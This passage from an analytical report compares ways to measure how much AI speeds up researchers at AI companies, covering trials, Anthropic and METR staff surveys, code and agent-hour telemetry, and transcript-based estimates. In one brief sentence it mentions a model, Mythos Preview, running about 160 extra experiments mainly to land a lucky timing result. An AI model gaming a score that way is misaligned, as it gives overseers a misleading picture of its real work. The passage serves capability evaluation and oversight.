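The most direct fix is to run shorter, more intensive trials and perhaps pay developers more. A developer who won't go without AI for months might do so for a week, and with a short list of tasks the researchers can follow up on every unfinished one. But researchers can learn little from a week-long trial about work that takes a month, and developers can still put off their AI-friendly tasks until the trial is over. Higher pay also gets expensive quickly, because it has to rise as the tool becomes more useful.

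Researchers can also set the tasks themselves. Developers then can't hold back a favorite task, and researchers can reuse the same tasks when a new model comes out. However, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) objects that assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more done in their actual work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that studies in which developers bring their own work tend to be small, citing METR's first trial and another with 19 participants, in which AI resolved only about half of the developers' real tasks.

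Fixed tasks also let researchers drop the no-AI group. METR tried this in a pilot, which Bravansky and Mahamud described at the end of November 2026 in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. They randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data), and eight hours of active human time. The participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8×.

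The pilot's design avoids several of the problems that ruined the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so people have much less reason to refuse to take part. The pilot counts only active human time, which excludes the hours when an agent runs alone. And it compares a new model with an old one, which is arguably the comparison a company needs to notice that it has underestimated the new one. But the pilot can't measure the total uplift from AI, since nobody worked without it. It also used only one task, which had a clear numerical score, and a 1.8× gain there could go with a much smaller gain in research as a whole.

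Another option, proposed in *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, is to estimate the no-AI baseline instead of measuring it. Researchers would choose about 50 tasks, estimate how long each would take a person without AI, and then time people doing them with the latest tools. One example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs JavaScript code, which is estimated to take 80 hours by hand. If the average task takes an hour with AI, testing each new model costs around $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field like AI research. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours by hand, the calculated uplift would be twice the true figure. The same error would affect every model equally, though, so the change from one model to the next could still be about right.

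Bennett et al. (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, have registered a trial that scores people's work on set tasks against a rubric, with and without AI access. The same models also attempt every task with no human involved. This should separate what a model can do from what people achieve with it, which METR's first trial could not do by itself.

The third option is to randomize people instead of tasks. Each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing, so no one has a reason to hold tasks back. METR expects more people to refuse to take part in such a trial, because they risk losing AI completely. The results are also noisier, because differences between fast and slow programmers no longer cancel out. Suppose output varies so much that a developer one standard deviation above average gets twice as much done. With 28 people in each group, the standard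 error on the logarithmic scale is then 0.7 × √(2/28), or about 0.19, three times that of METR's estimate for its new developers. A trial that noisy would probably miss a 20% speedup, but it would still detect a doubling, which is 0.69 on the same scale. The noise is therefore tolerable when looking for missed capabilities, and refusals are the main obstacle. Cui and colleagues avoided refusals in 2022 by giving some developers the tool earlier than others, when few people depended on it.

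When a trial is impossible, economists can compare firms that adopted AI at different times, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Chen and Stratton (2026) did this for 718 firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* and estimated that agents raised the lines of code added by 30%. But the method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends, and nobody can check that directly.

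Finally, a researcher could pay people who already use AI to go without it for a while. The payment each person demands would measure what the tool is worth to them, and a high enough offer should bring in some of the heavy users who refused METR's $50 an hour. But the people AI helps most would demand the most money, so a limited budget would leave some of them out and bring back the selection effect. METR (2026) asked people about this hypothetically in its May 2026 survey of AI use, but hypothetical answers can't show how anyone's output would change. The closest real cases are bans. *AIDev* (2026) cites an estimate that a temporary regional restriction on language models lowered productivity by 6.4%. Nobody can decline to take part in a ban, but some people may find a way around it, and a researcher can't schedule one to coincide with a new model.

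### Trials inside AI companies

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have published a randomized trial of how much AI speeds up its own researchers. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 developers, but it studied learning, not research speed. AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among developers who used it to get explanations instead of handing over the work.

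Anthropic's published data on its own staff's output are observational. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Following the same people removes differences between employees, but it doesn't show whether the tools caused the rise. People may adopt a tool just when a project gets busy, and other things at the company were changing too.

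METR's 11-week review of Anthropic did not publicly fill the gap. Lorica's account of the review mentions no randomized trial, though the redacted parts of METR's assessment could describe an unpublished one. METR's later work hasn't repeated the 2025 design either. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its less polished research, includes a February study of transcripts from its staff's coding agents but, up to mid-November, no new trial comparing work with and without AI.

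An AI company could run a better trial than METR can, because it decides who gets a new model and when. For instance, during the six weeks when Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before its assessment, a random half of the researchers could have received the model three weeks later than the rest. Everyone would have kept the older models, and the company could have compared the two halves. People would still talk and share code, which would blur the difference, and three weeks may be too short for new habits to form. Half of the researchers would also have to wait for the company's best tool, and this delay would do the most harm when the tool is very good.

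## What staff surveys measure and how accurate they are

An AI company can ask its researchers how much AI helps them without running a trial. A survey takes days, doesn't require anyone to give up a tool, and can cover work that no trial has timed, such as choosing the next experiment. Anthropic surveyed its staff several times between August 2025 and April 2026, and used most of the results to help judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Survey answers may be wrong, since developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

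### Anthropic's surveys, August 2025 to April 2026

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work, with a 20% productivity gain. One in seven said that Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

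About half of the 132 respondents answered posts on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rest came from 20 teams that Anthropic approached directly, where 64 of 207 people replied. Anthropic suspects that keen users and people with strong opinions were more likely to respond. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, starts by asking for a name, and Anthropic warns that staff may have rated its product too favorably because their answers were not anonymous.

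A more important limitation for finding missed capabilities is that the survey doesn't distinguish between productivity gains above 100%. Staff chose one of eight bands, with one for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done, the highest being over 100% more in the same time. Someone who gets 2.1 times as much done and someone who gets ten times as much done both choose the top band. If Anthropic repeated this survey with a much better model, it would see more people in the top band, but not how much more they were getting done.

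For the Opus 4.5 system card in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code. They spent over two hours trying the model on their own AI research tasks, took notes, and then estimated their uplift. Anthropic had decided in advance that the survey would rule out the capability if fewer than half thought the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher and the median productivity boost was below 3×. Nobody thought the model had reached the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median boost was 100%, or 2×, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2×, so a rule based on the mean would probably not have cleared the model.

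In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6 and looked beyond the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged a drawback of this choice, that people can't judge a model well without a lot of experience using it. It asked whether three months of work on the model's scaffold and tools would probably make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model was already good enough. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes, decided that none of them really held that view, and reported the result as 0 of 16. This time it had no numerical rule and only expected that a model past the threshold would get many yes answers from most or all parts of the company.

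Anthropic asked about replacement again in the 18-person survey on Mythos Preview described earlier. The roughly 4× figure for that model comes from a separate poll, in which Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them "relative to zero AI assistance". The figure is a geometric mean, a kind of average that suits multipliers. Anthropic gave neither the exact question nor the number of respondents in the system card, but METR describes the poll as a 130-person Slack poll.

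| Survey | People | Productivity with AI | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, all Claude tools | 132, from Slack posts and 20 teams | 1.5× on average | Not asked |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | Median 2×, mean 3.2× | 0 of 18 said yes |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of staff | Median 2×, mean 2.5× | 5 of 16 said yes, 0 after follow-up |
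| Spring 2026, Mythos Preview | 18 | Not reported | 1 said yes, 4 gave it even odds in three months |
| Spring 2026, Mythos Preview | About 130, on Slack | Geometric mean about 4× | Not reported |

The reported multipliers rise from 1.5× to about 4×, but the survey respondents and questions changed along with the models. Opus 4.6 had a lower mean multiplier than Opus 4.5 despite being the better model overall, apparently because Anthropic had stopped recruiting mainly heavy users.

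The rise between February and April is harder to dismiss. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean of the same numbers, so the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was at most 2.5×, and April's 4× is at least 1.6 times that. Staff may have noticed a big improvement, but the Slack poll may also have attracted enthusiasts, and some February respondents may have compared Opus 4.6 with older AI tools instead of with no AI. A company that wants to measure the change from one model to the next has to keep the sample and the wording the same.

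Small samples can also miss a minority view. If 17% of staff thought a model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. These staff probably cluster in the teams whose work the model does best, and a survey of 16 may not reach those teams.

### How wording changes the answer

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends regular staff surveys to track how far AI companies have automated their research. Its sample questions are mostly about time, such as the percentage speedup on a task or the hours saved in a week. METR thinks the answers to questions like these usually overstate the figure companies want to know, because people who have AI also take on different tasks.

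Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week. With AI, she does all of her old work in 32 hours. In the other eight, she has agents build dashboards and small tools that would have taken her 80 hours by hand. She would never have spent 80 hours on them, because they are worth only about as much to her team as 12 hours of her old work. Three reasonable ways of calculating her uplift give quite different numbers:

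| What she compares | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the tasks she would have done without AI | 40 ÷ 32 | 1.25× |
| Time for the tasks she actually did with AI | (40 + 80) ÷ 40 | 3× |
| Worth of a week's work | (40 + 12) ÷ 40 | 1.3× |

An employee can truthfully say that AI makes her 3× faster even when her work is worth only 1.3 times as much as before. The gap exists because AI made some low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. METR gives a more extreme case, in which an academic spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI didn't help with the rest of the week's work, the speed uplift would be 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9×.

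METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer survey questions about productivity by considering the tasks they did with AI. This could matter, because staff estimated in the 2025 survey that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so the additional work was roughly a sixth of everything they did. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

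Value uplift can also be larger than speed uplift when AI lets people do valuable work they couldn't have done at all. A back-end engineer who built a complex user interface with Claude told Anthropic, "I would not have been able to do it, definitely not on time." No one can sensibly estimate how long that work would have taken without AI.

The value of the work a model does is a better guide than its speed to whether it is accelerating AI research, since an unneeded dashboard doesn't help develop the next model. But a model that does 80 hours of work in eight has shown an ability, even if nobody needed the result. When looking for missed capabilities, it is therefore worth asking staff about value and speed separately.

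Survey answers depend on what the question is about, even when it doesn't ask for a number. *EngThrive* (2026), which describes a framework for measuring developers' speed, ease of work and quality, reports that 88% of developers who regularly use AI say it lets them complete more tasks, but only 71% say it helps them deliver more value to customers and the business. Workplace culture also matters, since teams that actively promote AI are about 10% more confident that it raises productivity. Teams at AI companies are presumably an extreme case.

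Asking whether a model could replace a person sets a very high bar. Some of the staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 said it could sometimes finish an entry-level researcher's week-long task in under a day with some help, even though most of the group thought a full replacement unlikely. Anthropic later ran a longer survey about Mythos Preview and published it in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that most respondents still didn't expect a full replacement, but they gave the model nearly even odds of completing ambiguous week-long tasks and thought it would probably complete clearly scoped ones. A company that asks only about replacement could get a "no" from people who think the model is close to doing a week's work at a time.

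Survey results also depend on which average is used. If four people report uplifts of 2×, 2×, 4× and 16×, the median is 3×, the geometric mean is 4× and the ordinary mean is 6×. The highest estimate in the Opus 4.6 survey was a 700% gain. If all 16 people gave an estimate, leaving out that person would cut the mean gain from 152% to about 115%. METR sees a case for the geometric mean if people's errors are proportional to their answers, but says the deeper problem is that nobody knows how to convert individual answers into the speed of a company's AI progress.

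Someone looking for a missed capability should also examine the highest answers. A new ability may at first help only a few people whose work suits it or who have learned to use it, and the median won't move until about half the staff benefit. The highest answers are also the least reliable, so a company would have to check them one by one.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked one question about speed and three about value, where value meant whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. In short, the value questions were:

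- How many months would you have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median speed uplift was 3×, and the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4× and 2×. METR had expected speed uplift to exceed value uplift, but by a larger margin.

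Answers to METR's questions about value agreed less than it had hoped. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half as much value in one month, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected people to say they would need more copies of themselves than months, because several people can't divide up one person's work perfectly, but it found no clear sign of this. So even careful questions about value can give answers that differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is more than the difference between some models and their predecessors.

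METR also checked each person's answers for consistency. It gave points for oddities such as value and speed changing in opposite directions, or hours that added up to far more than a working week. It removed the 10 of the original 359 people who had more than five points. About a third of respondents had no points, and answers to the value questions were moderately correlated.

These checks catch careless answers but not mistaken beliefs that people report consistently. METR's respondents recalled a median value uplift of 1.3× for March 2025. In METR's first trial, centered on that month, developers forecast before each task that AI would save them 24% of the time, a speedup of about 1.3×. The people and their work were different, but the match suggests that the survey captured the same belief that proved wrong in the trial.

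METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. METR suggests that knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates either more accurate or too cautious. It also suggests that they may do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff were more accurate. If so, telling respondents about the trial before they answer might improve a survey, but it might also just teach them to give lower numbers.

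METR then examined the seven people who answered 10× or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work that two of them had done with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated the change in value. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of agents' abilities. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than more value. It had too little information about the other two. METR therefore couldn't confirm any tenfold gain in value, but it did find one person whose agents were doing something unusual, and such cases are useful to anyone looking for missed capabilities.

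METR's sample is not representative of AI companies. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. It paid around 70% of participants an average of $200 each. The results are better evidence of how question wording affects answers than of how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Do surveys overstate the effect of AI?

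The evidence that developers overestimate their gains from AI comes largely from METR's 2025 trial. METR adds that published surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments have. But some of that difference may be real progress, because most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys are from 2025 or later, when models could do much more. METR knows of only one study, its own, that collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people using the same measure. However, the freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial also estimated their gains, and their estimates were too low.

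If Anthropic's staff overrated their speed with Mythos Preview by the same factor as METR's developers, about 1.5, their reported 4× would become 2.7×. If they also answered about speed rather than value, and the gap between the two was the same as in METR's survey, where the median for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value, their value uplift would be roughly 1.2× to 1.8×. These are separate corrections, because METR's trial fixed the list of tasks in advance, so developers couldn't add low-value ones. Either correction may not apply at Anthropic, and the Copilot result suggests that the first might even go the other way. The poll is therefore compatible with both a modest gain in value and a fourfold one, and it's also uncertain how much a given gain speeds up a company's AI progress.

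The best argument for surveys is that they give quick evidence about research judgment, which is hard to get in any other way. An automated test needs a clear score, and it is difficult to score whether a researcher chose the right question or dropped a bad idea soon enough. A trial would have to run for months to measure the results of such choices, but staff can describe the choices within weeks of getting a new model.

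Staff descriptions of the models' weaknesses have also been fairly consistent. Users of Opus 4.5 told Anthropic that the model didn't understand the overall goal. Staff who assessed Opus 4.6 said that it lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans when it got new information, and lost track of context in large codebases. The weaknesses reported for Mythos Preview included taste, checking its own work, understanding the organization's priorities, and managing an ambiguous week-long task alone. These groups were small, but three of them describing similar weaknesses over five months is better evidence than any of the multipliers. If one of these complaints suddenly disappeared from staff reports, that would be a good reason to test the model again.

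Staff can still be slow to notice an improvement. Someone who gave the last model an ambiguous task and had to redo the work may not try again with the new one, and will go on reporting the old weakness. Staff can also overestimate a new model. Anthropic says that in the first weeks with Mythos Preview, staff made several claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. The company investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

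### What follow-up questions do to the answers

Anthropic had good reason to doubt the five people who said that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Several had given other answers that didn't fit with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. When Anthropic talked to them, it found that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and that others became more pessimistic on reflection. It expects such judgments to become much more ambiguous in future. It held no such conversations about Mythos Preview, though it suspected that they would have lowered the numbers.

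Anthropic doesn't report following up with the 11 people who said no, although they could have misread the question too. Rechecking just the yes answers can only reduce their number.

Suppose 4 of 16 people would say yes after careful thought and 12 would say no, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer at first. One of the four says no and three of the twelve say yes, so the first count is 6 of 16. The company then talks only to those six. Three change their answers, and the company reports 3 of 16. If it had talked to everyone, it would have found all four. In this example, the one-sided follow-up gets closer to the truth than the first count did, but it undercounts, which is the dangerous error for a company trying to find out whether it has missed something. The more often people wrongly say no, the larger the undercount.

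The follow-up conversation could push answers in the same direction. A yes could mean stricter safeguards and more work before a release, and the person asking is a colleague who wants to know why the respondent disagrees with most of the group. Someone who isn't sure may find it easier to back down, even if nobody intends to pressure them. Staff might also be inclined to exaggerate, since they work for the company that makes the model, but a follow-up that only looks for exaggeration will miss understatement. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with research claims about Mythos Preview, where it had mostly followed up on positive claims and so introduced some selection bias.

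It would be fairer to ask everyone the same follow-up questions, including those who said no. For example, the interviewer could ask them to name the hardest task the model had done for them that month. The interviewer should be someone outside the team that makes the decision, and the company should publish the answers from before and after the follow-up. Anthropic published both sets for Opus 4.6, so outsiders can see how much the follow-up changed the answers.

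METR also recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, define the question carefully, and survey enough people. It suggests asking managers or productivity researchers how much value employees gain from AI, since they may be less biased than the employees. Managers may see a team's output without knowing how much of it came from AI, but they would notice if the team's work improved, which is closer to what a company wants to know. The survey should also be short, because many of METR's participants complained of fatigue.

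The company survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) deals with some of the problems in Anthropic's 2025 questionnaire. Its 412 respondents, about 16% of the company's employees, answered anonymously. They reported the hours each AI tool had saved them in the past week, and could give a negative number if it had slowed them down. They also reported whether the tool had enabled work they would otherwise not have done, and how much time they had lost dealing with colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. An individual's estimate of time saved leaves out the time colleagues lose in this way. If an engineer saves three hours by having an agent write some code and a colleague spends two extra hours reviewing it, the engineer will report three hours saved, but the company has gained one.

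METR would also like to survey the same people again. Its respondents predicted a median value uplift of 2.5× for March 2027, and METR could ask them then what they think they have gained. Inside an AI company, researchers could predict how much each new model will help them and report back a few months later. This wouldn't show whether their estimates were right, since the predictions and the later reports would both be impressions. But if people consistently reported much larger gains than they had expected, the company would have a reason to check whether its tests had underestimated the model.

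## What usage logs, code counts and agent hours show

Survey answers depend on what people believe about their own work. An AI company also has telemetry, the records that its employees' tools keep automatically. Telemetry covers most of the staff, goes back years and costs little to collect. But it counts activity, such as lines of code, hours, dollars or experiments. Activity can rise because a model is more capable, but also because the model is cheaper, managers push people to use it, or the company has bought more chips.

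Most of the published figures come from two companies' reports on themselves, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Each company chose what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on such "patchy, voluntary releases."

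### Code written by AI

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code that never reach production. The company considers 80% a cautious figure because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generate.

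Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). In April 2025, Microsoft put its share at 20% to 30% in some projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. Meta's figure isn't comparable with the other two, because an agent can "assist" with a change while writing very little of it. It is also less informative because it is a target, which engineers can meet by using AI where it doesn't help.

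The share of code written by AI is a poor detector of missed capabilities because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose an engineer types 20 of every 100 lines by hand, and a better model cuts that to 4. She now types a fifth as much, but the AI share has only risen from 80% to 96%. A model that could automate research would push the share toward 100%, but so would a model that writes good code and can't choose which experiments to run. A high share also doesn't imply a large productivity gain. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has argued that even a 90% share would probably mean less than a doubling of engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

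Anthropic's other code count, lines merged per engineer, has no such ceiling. According to the body of the essay, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction also gives 8×, but relative to 2021 to 2025. The two comparisons can't both be exactly right, because output was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. If engineers merged twice as much in 2025 as before, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and 8 times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The 2024 baseline is safer because it comes before the rise.

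The two code counts also seem to imply too much human-written code. If each engineer merges 8 times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude writes just over 80% of them, the other lines amount to nearly 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are presumably not typing more by hand than they did before Claude wrote most of the code. More likely, much of the rest is generated automatically or is Claude's work that the records missed, so Claude's true share is probably well above 80%.

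Anthropic says the 8× figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate what the figure implies for researchers' total output, which also depends on how much of their work isn't coding. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have less reason to pad their code, but they now do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned someone to them for four years.

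Such cases are better evidence of ability than of speed, since making 800 fixes across unfamiliar code shows that a model can do such work, whatever the fixes were worth. They are also the cases companies like to report. METR (2026) cautions in a July note that accounts of AI's contributions to AI research are biased toward successes and hard to compare with human effort.

Line counts can also understate a model's ability. Anthropic's engineers have to review the code Claude writes, and the company says this has become a bottleneck. If a new model could write three times as much good code but reviewers were already at their limit, the number of merged lines would barely change. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes, so a later jump in merged lines might come from faster review rather than a model that writes better code.

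If a new model were much better than its tests suggested, code output might start growing faster soon after staff got it. Anthropic's chart bends twice, in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of suggesting it for someone to paste, and in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. But the first bend came when Anthropic gave its engineers a new tool as well as new models, and a count of lines of code can't show how much each contributed.

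### Spending and agent hours

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of coding agents by what an outside customer would pay for the same use. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the top 10% used more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), median spending was near zero in February, reached about $150 in June, stayed there into July, and then climbed steeply to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess at the cause of the climb is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

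If he is right, the jump in spending might be how an unexpectedly useful model shows up in a company's logs, and it appeared within weeks. But the jump could also have more ordinary explanations. If a new model costs three times as much per token, a researcher who uses it exactly as much as the old one goes from $150 to $450 a day. Longer reasoning and looser limits on staff use would also raise the bill. Comparing each model's token count with its price would show how much of the jump came from a change in behavior. Anthropic reasoned in the other direction in July, when it took its staff's lack of extra enthusiasm for Opus 5 as a sign that the model was no great advance.

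OpenAI also adds up how long its agents run. Before June 2026, the total was less than the hours people in its research organization worked. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) quoted the figure, and OpenAI repeated it in an essay about its business, under the heading "More work becomes worth doing".

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher per day measures only running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. An agent-workday is eight hours, so 3.1 of them make 24.8 hours, about what one agent per researcher would log by running day and night. The figure therefore doesn't show that each researcher has three assistants who each do a full day's work.

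An agent can run for an hour and do very little work, because it may be waiting for a test to finish or retrying a failed fix. eWeek reports that OpenAI's count includes subagents, which are agents started by other agents. If a researcher has four agents attempt the same problem and keeps the best answer, the log shows four times as many hours for one result. Agent time can also fall when models improve. If a new model finishes in one hour what the last one did in two, the same work counts as half as many agent-workdays.

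Three extra researchers would also decide what to work on, which agents mostly don't, and would need less supervision than agents do. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and concluded that human attention now limits what agents get done.

Agent hours don't convert to human hours at a fixed rate, and on some problems agents get much better results than people. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents looked for ways to have a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the share of a performance gap that each method closed, where 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone and 100% meant doing as well as the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents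 closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, or 100 eight-hour workdays, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents used roughly ten times as many workdays as the researchers, but nobody knows how long the researchers would have needed to reach 97%. The agents had a well-defined score to aim at, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic's ratio of agent time to human time looks higher than OpenAI's. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic ran six hours for every hour that employees worked. But that ratio covers the whole company and counts only interactive agents, while OpenAI's covers its research organization, so comparing them can't show whose models are better.

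If a model could run research by itself, agent hours would keep rising without much more human attention until the company ran out of chips, and would then follow the supply of chips. Agent hours would therefore be more informative alongside the hours people spend directing agents. If agent hours grow tenfold while human hours stay flat, either the agents need much less help or people have stopped checking them.

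### Experiments and requests for help

OpenAI also counts experiments per active experimenter. The number rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Codex use rose too, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a great deal over the same period.

Suppose someone ran ten experiments a week last year and runs twenty now, with twice as many chips. The agents may have contributed nothing, or they may have let one person keep twice as many chips busy. Dividing the number of experiments by computing power would help, but it wouldn't show whether the experiments were any good. The session in which Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly to get a lucky timing, would have looked excellent on this measure.

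The companies' own safety rules can also move these figures. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost, so the total hardly changed. The Astra figures alone would have shown a steep drop that did not reflect a change in the model's abilities.

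Requests for human help may be a cleaner signal, because a drop in them reflects human work that has disappeared. OpenAI found that the number of new posts a day has declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

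Nobody has much reason to inflate this number, and troubleshooting holds up research. But more reliable infrastructure, better documentation or fewer new hires would also reduce requests for help. An Anthropic employee regretted the same change there because asking colleagues for help used to build relationships in a way that asking Claude doesn't. A model that could automate research would presumably drive these requests close to zero, but so would one that was merely good at fixing infrastructure.

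### Estimating time saved from transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a session with a coding agent, including what the person typed and what the agent did. METR's February study used transcripts to estimate time savings without a trial. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026, and processed them as follows:

1. One model, GPT-4o, shortened each long transcript by summarizing what the agent had done. It kept the changes to the code in full.
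2. A stronger model, GPT-5, worked out which of the person's requests had succeeded. It then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the same successful output without AI.
3. The instructions told GPT-5 to leave out failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs that the agent itself had introduced.
4. To measure the time people actually spent, the author divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each one in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents.
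5. For each person and day, the author divided the estimated time without AI by the time spent with it.

If GPT-5 estimates that a day's successful output would have taken 12 hours by hand, and the person was active in 18 ten-minute windows, or three hours, the time savings factor is 4×. Estimates of this factor ranged from about 1.5× to 13×.

| Staff member | Agents running at once, on average | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
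|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.6× |
| B | 1.6 | 4.1 | 6.3× |
| C | 1.5 | 3.9 | 5.1× |
| D | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.9× |
| E | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.3× |
| F | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2× |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1× |

People who ran more agents at once tended to save more time. Staff member A often has more than ten terminal sessions open and writes detailed plans so that agents can work alone for one to three hours or more. METR's trials asked developers to do one task at a time, and the author thinks this design may have understated what AI can do for people who work like A.

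The author calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on a person's real uplift. One reason is that people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done, which made up about 47% of the estimated time in eight pull requests that one staff member checked by hand. Another is that the transcripts cover only work given to Claude Code, so they leave out meetings and other work that AI speeds up less.

GPT-5 also tends to overestimate how long people would need. Its estimates differed from 34 staff estimates by a factor of two to three on average, and were usually higher. It often counts a task as successful when the user just left, and it can't detect when a later session undid the work. Staff are also faster at their specialties than a generic engineer would be. When several staff were asked how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, every answer was below the calculated speedup.

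Staff member A's figures show why the bound is needed. Working at 11.6× for 11.3 hours a day, A would produce about 130 hours of ordinary engineering work, or about sixteen people's daily output. In one transcript with a factor of 196×, A wrote two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, a job GPT-5 estimated would take 13 hours by hand.

The bound is soft because some errors go the other way. People may gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, although the author thinks this unlikely for these seven. Counting typed messages can also make the factor too high, because half an hour spent reading an agent's output without typing isn't counted. It can make the factor too low as well, because a single short message counts as ten minutes.

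Transcripts have an advantage over randomized trials for finding a missed capability because nobody has to work without AI, so the method still works when a model becomes too useful to give up. A company could run the same prompts on the transcripts from each new model. GPT-5's tendency to overestimate would then affect every model roughly equally, so a jump from 4× to 10× would be hard to explain away completely. The author hopes AI companies will do this with their own transcripts.

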